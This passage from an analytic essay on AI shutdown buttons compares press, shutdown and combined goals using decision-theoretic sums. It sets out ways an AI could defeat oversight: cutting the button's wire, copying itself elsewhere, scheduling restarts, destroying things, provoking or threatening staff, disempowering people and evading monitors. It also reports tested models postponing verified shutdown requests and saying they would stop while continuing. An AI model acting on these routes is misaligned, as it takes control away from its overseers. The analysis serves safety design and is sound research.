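This affects whether designers can apply test results from one environment to another. Suppose that every nearly optimal agent in the test environment reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. Gunter and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently similar environment, agents at least twice as close to the optimum reach one in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, as long as no other state closely resembles a safe one. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can prevent nearly optimal agents from ever reaching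 a safe state.

An AI that sets a timer before it stops is playing dead in this sense. It could schedule a program to restart it next week and then end all its processes, and a meter of computing use would read zero until then. The button therefore has to cancel any scheduled restart as well as end the processes.

Reaching a safe state eventually may not be enough, either. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step will take a million steps on average to stop, and it could do a great deal of harm first. Gunter and colleagues also point out that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist shutdown beforehand.

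### Whether it pays to prepare before pressing

An AI that has completely stopped can't keep checking whether it succeeded. As Goldstein and Robinson observe, any entrenchment about shutdown has to come before the successful attempt. A partial halt doesn't give the same protection. Conitzer worries that an AI might first launch other powerful AIs to make sure it shuts down, and they could keep checking after it was gone. It might also make major changes to the world to keep its plan from failing or to support its backup plans.

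Goldstein and Robinson consider an extreme case in which an AI fears that if its first attempt to get shut down fails, people will never let it try again. The AI might then want to disempower humanity before trying. They answer that people might stop the AI from disempowering them, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown is more reliable.

Their argument can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the probability that pressing the button now succeeds. Preparation would raise this to *q*′, but with probability *b* people notice and block the AI for good. Preparing first then succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)*q*′, so it pays only if (1 − *b*)*q*′ > *q*. In other words, *b* must be below 1 − *q*/*q*′:

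| Chance that pressing now works (*q*) | Chance after preparation (*q*′) | Preparation pays only if the risk of being blocked is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 4.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.09% |

A more reliable button gives the AI less reason to prepare. Even perfect preparation can't raise the chance of success above 1, so the AI gains nothing by preparing if *b* is at least 1 − *q*. Designers therefore don't have to guess how good the preparations might be, but they do have to know the AI's own estimates of *q* and *b*, because those determine what it does.

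The argument is weakest for the most capable AIs, which may be confident that nobody could block them. It also does little to discourage preparations that people are unlikely to notice, such as renting a spare server. An AI that wants to stop soon would have less reason to prepare. Suppose the delay from preparing reduces the value of shutdown to the AI by 0.1 percent. With *q* = 0.999 and *q*′ = 0.9999, preparing is worth at most 0.9999 × 0.999 = 0.9989, so pressing now is better even if nobody could notice the preparations. With *q* = 0.95 and *q*′ = 0.999, preparing is worth 0.998 after the same delay, so the AI prepares.

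Goldstein and Robinson add, at a reviewer's suggestion, that people who catch an AI trying to disempower them can let it shut down. That would end the immediate danger, but it also weakens the deterrent. Suppose *q* is 0.95, *q*′ is 0.999 and people catch the AI half the time. If they keep it running when they catch it, preparing first leads to shutdown with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995. If they always shut it down, the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.4995 = 0.9995, which is higher than the 0.95 from pressing now. The AI is deterred only if it expects people to shut it down in fewer than about 90 percent of the cases where they catch it, but people who have just caught a dangerous AI have strong reason to shut it down. The problem applies to an AI that accepts shutdown by any route, but not to one that wants its own press to cause the shutdown.

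### Second tries and postponed presses

The inequality assumes that a failed press is the AI's last chance. If the AI can try again without penalty, it should press first and prepare only if the press fails. Suppose preparing first would succeed with probability *x*. Pressing first, then preparing if the press fails, succeeds with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*. This is higher than *x* unless *q* is 0 or *x* is 1. With *q* = 0.95 and *x* = 0.99, it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.9995.

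Designers can therefore remove much of the reason to prepare by leaving the button within reach after a failed press. But pressing again won't help if the button is dead, just as it didn't help with the decoy. After a few failures, the AI will conclude that the button is probably dead and look for another way to shut down. By then it is outside the inner sandbox, so a second button with separate wiring is a sensible precaution.

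A secondary objective gives the AI a different reason to wait. Suppose again that shutdown is worth 100 more to it than carrying on, and that an hour of useful work is worth 1. The AI has just reached a working button and thinks it has a 0.5 percent chance per hour of losing access. Another hour of work gains 1, against an expected loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the AI works instead of pressing. An hour later the calculation is the same, so it may put off the press indefinitely.

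The safety valve would fail silently in this case, because the AI has the dangerous ability and a way to stop, but doesn't stop. The designers could fix the example by giving the AI a penalty of 2 for each hour of delay, which outweighs the value of the hour's work. Conitzer's instruction to shut down quickly and Gunter and colleagues' five-minute limit serve the same purpose.

### What the button has to be like

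These sums help explain why Conitzer asks for a button that is extremely simple, fast and reliable. Reliability raises *q*. Speed matters because the AI, or its copies, can keep acting between the press and the halt. The AI can more easily see that a simple button works, so it has less to investigate first. A simple button should also leave fewer ways to register a press without triggering the halt.

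A wide halt is hard to make simple and fast, because the button must track down every instance, cancel every scheduled job and find every successor. The designers can avoid most of this work by keeping everything the AI runs inside one enclosure and having the button cut the power to all of it. The outer sandbox would then have to prevent the AI from starting programs anywhere else.

The law requires much less. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For AI in machinery, the European Commission must add matching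 requirements to the separate machinery rules, also by 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards that would set out the details were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Article 14 doesn't mention copies of a system or programs it has started, and it gives the button to people but doesn't specify whether the AI may press it too.

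## Giving the AI the goal of pressing the button

Designers who build a button that halts the AI must still decide what the AI should want. The simplest choice is the press goal, under which the AI cares only about the button being pressed.

The main attraction of making the press the goal is that it is a single event that both the AI and its trainers can observe. Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward each time it presses the button. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes explains that such training should be easy because the AI sees the same conspicuous thing just before every reward, so the learning algorithm can easily link the two. A goal like being helpful has no comparable event for the algorithm to link to reward.

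The press goal also avoids the dispute over what an AI means by "itself", because the goal of pressing a button doesn't depend on which copies count as the AI. It also gives the AI no reason to end its own existence by destructive means. Conitzer worries that an AI with the shutdown goal might shut itself down by blowing up the world. An explosion would also destroy the button, so an AI that still wants the button pressed has a reason to prevent the explosion.

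### Pressing without stopping

Conitzer, like Goldstein and Robinson, points out that the AI may find a way to press the button without shutting down. *The shutdown problem*, a forum essay on keeping AI agents under control, explains that pressing a shutdown button transmits a signal, which causes the agent to stop. An AI whose only goal is to press the button can cut the wire, block the signal or replace the program that receives it, then press the button and keep running, so the designers again have a button that doesn't stop the AI.

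The connection between the button and the shutdown may also fail by accident. Soares and colleagues want an AI to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers. An AI whose goal is to press the button has no reason to do either, because pressing a broken button also achieves that goal.

In many of today's agents, a shutdown request takes effect only if the agent itself acts on it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check that the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 percent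 in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown on one of the programming tasks and then postponed it to submit a finished repair. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued its next command without explicitly refusing. None of these models had a goal of being stopped, so the results are little evidence of how an AI with the press goal would behave. But they show that a "button" that only sends the agent a message can fail without any tampering.

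### What the AI gains by disabling the halt

An AI that can disable the halt may still have little reason to do so. Suppose it wants a single press and nothing else, and is 99 percent sure that pressing now will count. If the button is meant to halt it and it is still running after the press, it knows that something went wrong and can try again. The remaining risk is that a decoy will stop it before it reaches the real button. Disabling the halt would let it survive and check, but even perfect checking could add only 1 percentage point to its chance of success. If a failed attempt to disable the halt would permanently prevent it from pressing the button, it will make the attempt only if the risk of failure is at most 1 percent.

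A secondary objective gives the AI a much stronger motive to disable the halt before pressing the button. Suppose the press is worth 100 and the AI expects to do another 50 hours of useful work, worth 1 an hour, if it keeps running. It gets 100 by pressing a working button and 150 by disabling the halt first. An AI that wants as many presses as possible gains even more from disabling the halt, as the table shows for the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier.

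| What the AI wants | Value of pressing now and stopping | Value if it disables the halt first | Highest risk of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One press and nothing else | 0.99 | at most 1 | 1% |
| One press, then 50 hours of useful work | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| As many presses as possible | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The AI that counts presses would spend up to 458 steps disabling the halt. If disabling it took longer, pressing the button once immediately would be the better choice.

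If the designers do use the press goal, these figures are a reason to choose the arrangement in which the AI has no secondary objective and works only because people have promised it access to the button. Giving the press absolute priority over the work would also help, because the AI would then take no extra risk with the press for the sake of the work. It would still prefer a disconnected button if disconnecting it didn't make the press less likely.

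The designers want the press only as a means to shutdown, but an AI given the goal of pressing the button treats the press as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small model to show what can happen when an agent can repeat the means but seldom reach the end. The agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets to a stepping stone, where each step gives it a reward of −1. From there it can move on to a valuable goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state. If the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a round trip takes about 102 steps and earns a total reward of 99.

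If the designers mistakenly reward the stepping stone with 5 per step, a round trip earns 105 by this measure, or about 1 per step, while standing on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent stays there and never reaches the goal, which is the worst it can do by the true measure. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their model, even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also describe an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because its learned reward function kept rewarding it for being close.

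Marklund and colleagues apply the argument to shutdown, saying that an AI rewarded for steps towards being shut down may stay on to keep collecting the reward. Pressing the button is one of those steps. Their argument applies to an AI that values every press, but not to one that wants a single press, since it gains nothing by pressing again.

### What counts as the button

So far the AI has wanted the button its designers had in mind. Rewarding presses in training doesn't guarantee this, because several ideas of a press fit the same experience:

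| What the AI counts as a press | How it could get one and keep running |
|---|---|
| The designers' button going down | Disconnect the button, then press it |
| Any similar button going down | Press some other red button |
| A copy of the button going down | Build a copy that is connected to nothing |
| A signal on the wire behind the button | Cut the wire further along, then send the signal |
| The sight of a press | Play a video of one |

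A copy is especially easy to make if the button is virtual, as Conitzer expects, because the AI may be able to write one in a few lines of code without leaving the inner sandbox. The AI would then achieve its goal without pressing the real button, so the button would fail as a safety valve.

In the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes and a reader debated how an agent's idea of the button might change. The reader thought that a very simple agent would be happy with videos of the button being pressed. A somewhat smarter one would care about the actual button, and a smarter one still would notice the wire behind it, leading to the agent's own reward circuit. The designers would have to stop this progression at exactly the right point, which the reader thought was delicate.

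Byrnes replied that he meant an agent that keeps learning during use. If it watches a video of a press and no reward follows, it learns that the video is not a real press. He said the same elsewhere about an agent that starts to want other red buttons pressed. He also does not think that understanding the wire would necessarily make the agent want to bypass the button. He argued that an agent judges a plan by what it values now, so one that values presses of the real button would see tearing open the wall as ruining the best thing in the world. He compared this to knowing how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it. But he accepted that an agent that did short the wire would get hooked and want to do it again.

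His reply is fairly convincing about videos and other red buttons, but it doesn't help with a disconnected shutdown button. If a sensor on the button triggers the reward, the reward arrives whether or not the press stops the AI, so the AI never learns from experience that the halt matters. It may even learn the opposite, because an AI that presses a disconnected button collects its reward and keeps running, so it can collect another, much like the agent that shorted the wire. An AI that stops learning when its training ends, as most language models do, doesn't even get the corrections about videos and copies.

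A digital signature could help an AI tell the real button from a copy. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without a signature check, in which they hid shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read during a task. The models should have ignored these requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32, while Claude Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. Without the check, however, Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23 percent of the genuine requests on the command-line tasks, up from zero with the check, and Qwen failed to comply with 47.5 percent. Models that can't verify a request tend either to obey fakes or to ignore real ones. With a signature, copies and videos would not count as presses, but the designers' own button would still carry a valid signature after the AI had cut its wire.

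### Who has to press it

The goal that "the button be pressed" doesn't specify who presses it. If anyone's press counts, the staff can press the button whenever they like and the AI has no reason to resist, because the press achieves its goal. But if an engineer disconnects the halt and presses the button to test it, that press also achieves the goal, and the AI keeps running with only its secondary objective left to pursue.

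If only the AI's own press counts, the test does no harm. However, a staff member who presses the button first makes the AI fail, so the AI has a reason to keep people away from the button. The AI also has to decide what counts as its own press, since it might use a robot arm, write a script, or ask a helper.

Under either version, people who cut the power without touching the button prevent the press, so until the AI reaches the button, it has the same reason as the coffee robot to stay on. The designers could avoid this by counting every off-switch as the button, if the AI's goal is also satisfied when someone else presses it.

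The goal could also be that a person presses the button, as with Byrnes's reward button. This suits a promise of shutdown in return for work, because people decide when to press it. It doesn't suit a safety valve, because an AI that has escaped the inner sandbox could no longer stop itself and would have to persuade, trick or frighten somebody into pressing the button.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would rule out all three versions, because he wants an AI that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press of its shutdown button. Thorstad would let the AI try to cause the press, because an AI may do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. If the goal is meant as a safety valve, it should probably be worded to count a press by the AI, or by staff who mean to stop it, but not a test. The AI would then have to judge what people intend, so the goal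 would no longer be about a single observable event.

### Protecting the wire or redefining the press

Designers can help ensure that a press stops the AI by making the connection between the button and the shutdown mechanism hard to break. Arbital's *Utility indifference* warns that it isn't enough to add code to the AI that suspends it when somebody presses a button. An AI that can edit its code can remove that code, so the shutdown mechanism should be outside the AI's reach. The designers can also make the AI run only while it receives a steady signal, which a press interrupts. Cutting the wire would then stop the AI, so it would have to forge the signal to survive a press.

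The strength of protection needed depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants one press and nothing else will leave the wire alone if it expects tampering to fail more than 1 percent of the time. If it also has 50 hours of work to look forward to, it must expect failure more than a third of the time. An AI that counts presses must be almost certain of failure. These thresholds apply to the AI's own estimates, which designers may misjudge because the valve is meant for an AI whose abilities have surprised them.

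Soares and colleagues object to this kind of repair. They compare it to adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They were writing about penalties for deceiving the programmers, which leave the AI looking for forms of deception that the penalties don't cover. Protected wiring likewise leaves the AI looking for a way round it. One way is to leave the wiring alone, start a copy on another computer and then press the button. The button stops the original, but the copy carries on with the secondary objective.

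The designers could instead change what counts as a press. If the button has to be connected when it goes down, the AI gains nothing by cutting the wire first, but it can still copy itself elsewhere before pressing. The designers can rule that out too by counting a press only if it stops the AI and all its copies. A disconnected button, a replica or a video is then useless to the AI. But an AI with this goal wants to press the button and be shut down by that press, which is the same as the combined goal. Its trainers have to check that everything stopped before they reward it, and the AI again needs a view about which copies are "itself".

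## Giving the AI the goal of being shut down

An AI with the goal of being shut down gains nothing by cutting the wire behind the button, because a press that leaves it running doesn't achieve its goal. If the wire breaks by accident, the AI has a reason to repair it or tell the staff, which an AI with the goal of having the button pressed does not. The staff can also use any other off-switch, such as pulling the plug, because that achieves the AI's goal too. It therefore lacks the motive for staying on that a robot has when its goal is to fetch coffee.

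### What an AI can know about its own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson add an argument based on René Descartes's claim that anyone who is thinking can be certain of existing. An AI can be wrong about having made a thousand paperclips. But if being shut down means no longer existing, an AI that is thinking can be certain that it has not shut down, and once it has shut down, it no longer exists to doubt that it succeeded.

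Goldstein and Robinson add the condition about existence themselves. It is important because if shutdown means only that the AI is using very little computing power, an AI could be shut down and still be thinking.

The argument also covers only the present. If the goal is to be shut down at least once, a running AI can't tell just by thinking whether it was shut down earlier. It has to consult a log, and since the log may be wrong, it can keep checking, like the paperclip maker. An AI about to press the button also can't be certain that nobody will restart it.

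An AI that knows it has failed to get shut down will also keep trying. If the button doesn't work, the AI notices that it is still running and looks for another way to stop, which may be much worse than pressing the button.

### Destructive ways to stop

In Conitzer's extreme example, an AI blows up the world to stop itself. Goldstein and Robinson similarly suggest that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. Such an AI need not be hostile to anyone. Its goal gives no weight to whatever else the explosion destroys, so it compares the explosion with another method of shutting down only by how likely each is to work.

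If a failed press would leave the bomb within reach, the AI does best to press the button first, and the danger arises only if the button fails. But an AI that expects a single attempt will choose the more reliable method. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to it and the bomb would work with probability 0.9999. The designers can make the AI count the damage as a loss, and the loss needed to deter it depends on the best harmless alternative:

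| Best harmless way to stop | Chance that it works | Loss needed to deter the AI from using the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent buttons, pressed together | 0.999999 | none |
| One button | 0.999 | more than 0.0009 |
| Asking the staff, who agree half the time | 0.5 | more than 0.4999 |
| None | 0 | more than 0.9999 |

Even a slight concern for the damage is enough if there is a good button, but otherwise the AI must care about the damage almost as much as it cares about shutdown.

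An AI with the goal of being shut down must also give some weight to other objectives, such as looking after people. If shutdown takes absolute priority, those objectives matter only when choosing between options that are equally likely to lead to shutdown, and the AI will accept any amount of damage for a slightly better chance of shutdown. Thorstad's point that an AI may have many goals at once is reassuring, as long as the designers let the other goals count against shutdown.

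Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* requires that a generally intelligent AI with a safe shutdown goal switch itself off and do nothing else, even if it could bring about any other outcome directly. The plain shutdown goal doesn't meet this requirement, because an explosion would satisfy it as well as a quiet halt would. Making the AI indifferent between all outcomes doesn't work either, because it would then have no reason to stop. It would also have no reason to do harm, but whatever its internal processes happened to produce could still be harmful.

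Only a very capable AI, or one with very careless owners, could blow up the world to shut itself down. A less capable AI could still do damage on a smaller scale. For example, an agent with administrator rights might stop itself by crashing a server that also runs a hospital's appointment system, if that were easier than ending its own process.

### Provoking people into switching it off

An AI that can't reach the button may try to make somebody else press it. Arbital describes an AI that builds a robotic arm to press its own button, and says it would be more worrying if the AI motivated its programmers to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that people use a shutdown button when an AI misbehaves, so an AI that wants the button pressed has a reason to misbehave.

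Their model shows how little it takes. An AI gets a value *v* from its normal work if nobody presses the button and *c* if somebody does. The chance of a press is *p*. Misbehaving raises this chance by *d*, but reduces the value of the work by *x*. The AI misbehaves if

*c* > *v* + *x*(1 − *p* − *d*)/*d*.

Suppose the work is worth 10 to the AI, and misbehaving reduces that to 6 and raises the chance of a press from 5 to 85 percent. The AI misbehaves if shutdown is worth more than 10.75, which is only slightly more than the work is worth. If shutdown is worth 110, the AI misbehaves even if doing so raises the chance of a press by only 4 percentage points.

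*The shutdown problem* proves that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, agents will often try to get the button pressed, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. As Thorstad explains, one assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would violate this assumption once people had told it what they wanted. Such respect could also restrain a shutdown-seeking AI, but only if respecting people's wishes is among its goals.

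### Why threats suit this AI

In the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, a reader argued that an AI seeking shutdown has a strong incentive to anger people whenever that is easier than finishing its task. For demanding tasks, such as automating safety research, failing badly is much easier than succeeding. The reader also saw no compelling reason for the AI to stop at threats, because carrying one out would make people more eager to switch it off as long as it could do more harm if left running.

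Another reader replied that any AI whose goal depends on what people do might threaten them. The first reader answered with the example of an AI that wants to make staples and threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a factory. The threat is risky for the AI because people will respond by trying to switch it off, which would end its staple-making. If a shutdown-seeking AI threatens to blow up the building unless it is shut down, switching it off gives it what it demanded. People also have more reason to give in to this AI, because shutting it down directly stops the harm it is causing, while the staple-maker might take the $100 and carry on making threats.

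This argument is convincing about the incentive, but the danger depends on how people respond. The second reader wanted people to commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat, so that it has no need to carry the threat out. The reader accepted that this makes the AI useless for the moment, but expected it to push developers towards better-aligned systems. This commitment also makes threats more effective, so an AI that can frighten people may never do any work.

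Goldstein and Robinson propose a "slow shutdown", in which staff reduce a misbehaving AI's computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown. The AI may then judge that doing its task is a better way to get shut down than misbehaving.

Whether this works depends on how much the AI minds waiting. Suppose the value of shutdown to it falls by 0.1 percent per hour, and it trusts a promise of shutdown in return for work with probability 0.95. It also thinks that provoking the staff would work with probability 0.9:

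| What the AI does | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Completes a 10-hour task | 0.94 |
| Completes a 100-hour task | 0.86 |
| Provokes the staff, who switch it off within an hour | 0.90 |
| Provokes the staff, who take 1,000 hours to switch it off | 0.33 |

The AI does the short task but would rather provoke the staff than do the long one. If the shutdown is slow, the AI prefers even the long task to provoking them. But a perfectly patient AI values a slow shutdown as highly as a fast one. If that AI were certain that people would always give in, it would value provoking them at 1 and the promise at only 0.95.

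People may be more willing to carry out a slow shutdown than a threat to keep a misbehaving AI running, because a slow shutdown removes the danger quickly. The 2023 draft suggested another deterrent, with separate buttons for a "happy shutdown", which the AI wants, and a "sad shutdown", which it wants to avoid. The staff could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. But this gives the AI a reason to prevent people from pressing one of its off-switches, which is the problem the shutdown goal was meant to solve.

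### Treating provocation as a design flaw

Goldstein and Robinson see manipulation as a sign that the designers have built the AI's environment badly. In their example, an AI that should produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones to get people to shut it down. The designers shut it down, then adjust the next version so that disturbing pictures bring it less reward than cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs that have passed safety checks to help design these environments.

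The 2023 draft went further and claimed that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would shut down. The published paper rightly omits this claim, since an AI can do harm before anyone switches it off. Learning from mistakes works when the first mistake is a disturbing picture, but much less well when the AI begins by killing thousands of people. Another reader of the draft thought such killing would be the surest way for an AI to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether anyone could design a suitable environment for a superintelligent AI.

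Conitzer similarly says that if an AI can manipulate people but can't reach the button, the inner sandbox is too strong, though the website that opens the sandbox may already be enough of a way out. The website may work for an AI that relies on persuasion, but provoking people takes less skill. An AI that could never talk a stranger into visiting a website may still be able to insult its users until they switch it off.

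In *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a reader asks whether the AI would immediately bully its operators into shutting it down. The author replies that it could do so only if it understood its situation, and that such understanding is one of the things the tripwire is meant to detect. That is true of deliberate bullying, but an AI could also learn by trial and error that offensive answers are followed by shutdown, without understanding why. Provocation probably requires less of the AI than any other way the shutdown goal can fail, so designers should look for it in early tests.

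### Fear of being switched back on

A temporary shutdown wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants to be off forever. Arbital describes one that builds a second AI to take over all the matter in the universe, so that nothing could reactivate the first. Readers of both forum posts imagined an AI that, before shutting down, kills or permanently disempowers everyone who might restart it, or leaves a successor to do so.

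A reliable button doesn't remove the AI's incentive to disempower people if someone might restart it later. Suppose the button works perfectly, but the AI expects a 30 percent chance of being restarted one day, so pressing now gives it a 70 percent chance of staying off for good. If disempowering people first would raise that to 99 percent, the attempt is worthwhile to the AI unless the risk of being permanently prevented from shutting down is more than 1 − 0.7/0.99, or about 29 percent. With no chance of a restart, the AI would gain nothing by disempowering people first.

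The AI would have good reason to expect a restart. *Mr. Meeseeks* says that owners can always turn the AI back on, although they should think hard before restarting one that has passed a tripwire. Conitzer fears that people will repeatedly restart the AI and strengthen the inner sandbox so that the AI does its job instead of stopping. Goldstein and Robinson's answer to manipulation also relies on trying again with a new version, which would trouble the AI only if it regarded that version as itself.

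The designers could give the AI a goal of temporary shutdown, so that a later restart doesn't undo its success. Goldstein and Robinson point out that such an AI may want to protect itself while it is off. Before shutting down, it might set up cyber defences to stop people from permanently disabling it, especially if it also has a secondary objective to resume later. They think an AI that seeks permanent shutdown may have less reason to do this. They are probably right about defences against deletion, but they underestimate how much an AI seeking permanent shutdown would want defences against a restart.

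A third possibility is an AI that wants to be off as soon as possible and doesn't care what happens afterwards:

| What the AI wants | If people restart it later | If people delete it while it is off |
|---|---|---|
| To be off forever | its goal fails | its goal is secure |
| To be off for a while, then return to a secondary objective | it can resume its work | it loses the work |
| To be off as soon as possible, whatever happens later | it doesn't care beforehand | it doesn't care beforehand |

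This last kind of AI is the safest, and it is the kind *Mr. Meeseeks* intends. If somebody restarts it, it will want to be off again, which is what the designers want from a safety valve. But like the AI that cares only about today's press, it can't be motivated by a distant promise, so it suits designs with a secondary objective better than those that rely on a promise.

A reader of the post overstated the danger in claiming that any version of the goal except this short-sighted one would lead the AI to destroy the world as it shut down. An AI with a small chance of being restarted and a large chance of being caught would do better just to stop. But the reader was right that short-sightedness isn't enough by itself, because an AI that cares only about the next few minutes will still take the fastest way to stop, even if it is destructive.

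Only an extremely capable AI could remove everyone who could restart it, but a less capable one could still delete its backups or change the passwords its operators need. This would destroy a useful system and the evidence of what it had done. Arbital suggests that it would be better for the AI to safely call off its existing plans and save itself to disk with its log files intact, but calls this goal harder to specify.

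### Switching off and on again

An AI that wants as many shutdowns as possible has a reason to want restarts, because each one lets it be shut down again. A reader of the 2023 draft suggested that such an AI might take control of both the off-switch and the on-switch and keep turning itself off and on forever.

Suppose each shutdown is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the AI can arrange to restart and stop again every ten steps. An endless series of shutdowns is worth 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5, compared with 1 for a single permanent shutdown. The AI can't restart itself while it is off, so it must set up a timer or a helper in advance and protect it from interference. The AI also needs its hardware and power supply to last, so it has a reason to survive, like the AI that counts presses.

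An AI wouldn't need much intelligence to arrange its own restarts, because setting a program to relaunch on a schedule is a routine job for a software agent. Simple learning systems have found similar loops. Marklund and colleagues cite a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances, collecting rewards without ever arriving. An AI rewarded for each shutdown could similarly learn to restart and shut down repeatedly.

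Conitzer mentions experiments in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in video games, even though death only sent them back to the beginning. They did so because the beginning had become too familiar to offer much novelty. These agents had no goal about shutdown, but the experiments suggest that what follows a restart can affect how even fairly simple learners behave.

Telling the AI that only its first shutdown counts would end the loop but bring back another problem. The same reader pointed out that an AI that cares only about its first shutdown might turn itself back on and then do whatever it liked.

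### When using little computing power counts as being off

Goldstein and Robinson expect advanced AIs to monitor their own computing use anyway, to plan their work efficiently, so the AI would already have the measurement it needs to apply their threshold for computing use. The threshold is also much easier to state than a goal like human flourishing.

But a low reading doesn't guarantee that the AI is harmless. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent of the computing power the AI normally uses. The AI could build a version of itself that does the same work with 0.5 percent, and that version would count as shut down. The AI could also cut its computing use briefly and then resume, unless the definition says how long the reading must stay low. A threshold of zero would rule out any small background program that has to keep running to check the meter.

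The threshold also conflicts with slow shutdown, a punishment for misbehaving that leaves the AI almost off. If the designers set the threshold a little too high, slow shutdown rewards the AI instead.

Another reader of the draft raised the opposite possibility, that an AI able to rewrite its own code could replace itself with a program that does nothing. This would be an acceptable shutdown. The reader added that the AI might instead commit itself to doing nothing, and the outcome would then depend on whether it counts that as being shut down. An idle AI is harmless only while it stays idle. The "safe states" that Gunter and colleagues use avoid this problem, but they are much harder to check than a meter.

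Current models can say they will stop and then act differently. In the recorded developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, 18.5 percent of the failures they classified by reason involved a model agreeing to stop, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work, and then issuing the command to postpone the shutdown. The model may simply have confused the commands, but an AI that was confused in this way about its own goal could report a successful shutdown and keep running.

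### Helping other AIs to shut down

Conitzer also worries that an AI might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs reach theirs, even if it cares only about itself. Whether it would depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing actions. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. Evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good it would be to learn that the AI had taken it. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure, so the AI takes into account that similar AIs running the same procedure will choose alike.

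Suppose an AI thinks its own shutdown is 90 percent likely to succeed, and that staying a little longer to help others would lower this to 89 percent. If its attempt fails, similar AIs may help it, and they would succeed half the time. Because these AIs think as it does, it believes they are 80 percent likely to help if it helps, but only 20 percent likely if it doesn't.

The AI's probability of being shut down under the evidential rule is 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.934 if it helps and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.91 if it doesn't, so it helps. Functional decision theory can give the same answer if the similarity comes from a shared decision procedure. Under the causal rule, the AI's choice has no effect on whether the others help. Staying behind only makes its own attempt less reliable, whatever the chance that they help, so it shuts down immediately.

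Some help might be harmless, such as leaving a note about where the button is. But an AI able to break into other systems could do a lot of damage by shutting down the AIs in them, particularly if people depended on those AIs. A more reliable button limits this because, with the numbers above, the AI helps only if helping lowers its own chance of success by less than half the probability that its attempt would otherwise fail. With a button that works 99.9 percent of the time, it would accept a reduction of less than 0.05 percentage points.

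Conitzer suggests changing the goal to "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs", which might be enough. The AI would then gain nothing from their help. But if the designers used another AI to monitor it and switch it off, that shutdown would no longer count as success, so the AI would have a reason to evade the monitor.

A reader of *Mr. Meeseeks* used similar reasoning to argue that a clever AI would refuse to work for a promise of shutdown. People create such an AI because they expect it to accept the bargain. If AIs of this kind reliably refused, people would have no reason to create them, which is what an AI that would rather not exist would want. The reader thought even a slightly superhuman AI would work this out. The post's author replied that an AI with a secondary objective would want to do the task for its own sake, and that designers might be able to make it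 value having been created.

The argument for refusing the bargain depends on the AI regretting that it ever ran. An AI that only wants to be off from now on gains nothing from a refusal that would have prevented its creation, so it can accept the bargain if it trusts the people offering it. To refuse for this reason, an AI would also have to reason about what others would predict it to do, which is much harder than working out how to take a shortcut or annoy its users. Conitzer thinks such concerns may seem fanciful and doesn't expect them to arise in today's AI, but finds little comfort in that, because people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a human-level AI's thinking would be.

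## Joining the two: pressing the button and thereby shutting down

Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal to "press the button and thereby shut itself down". This excludes a disconnected button, which can satisfy an AI that wants only a press, and an explosion, which can satisfy an AI that wants only to be off. "Thereby" means that the press must cause the shutdown, so an AI that presses a disconnected button and later stops for another reason has not achieved the goal.

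### Six courses of action under three goals

| What happens | Press goal | Shutdown goal | Combined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI presses a working button | achieved | achieved | achieved |
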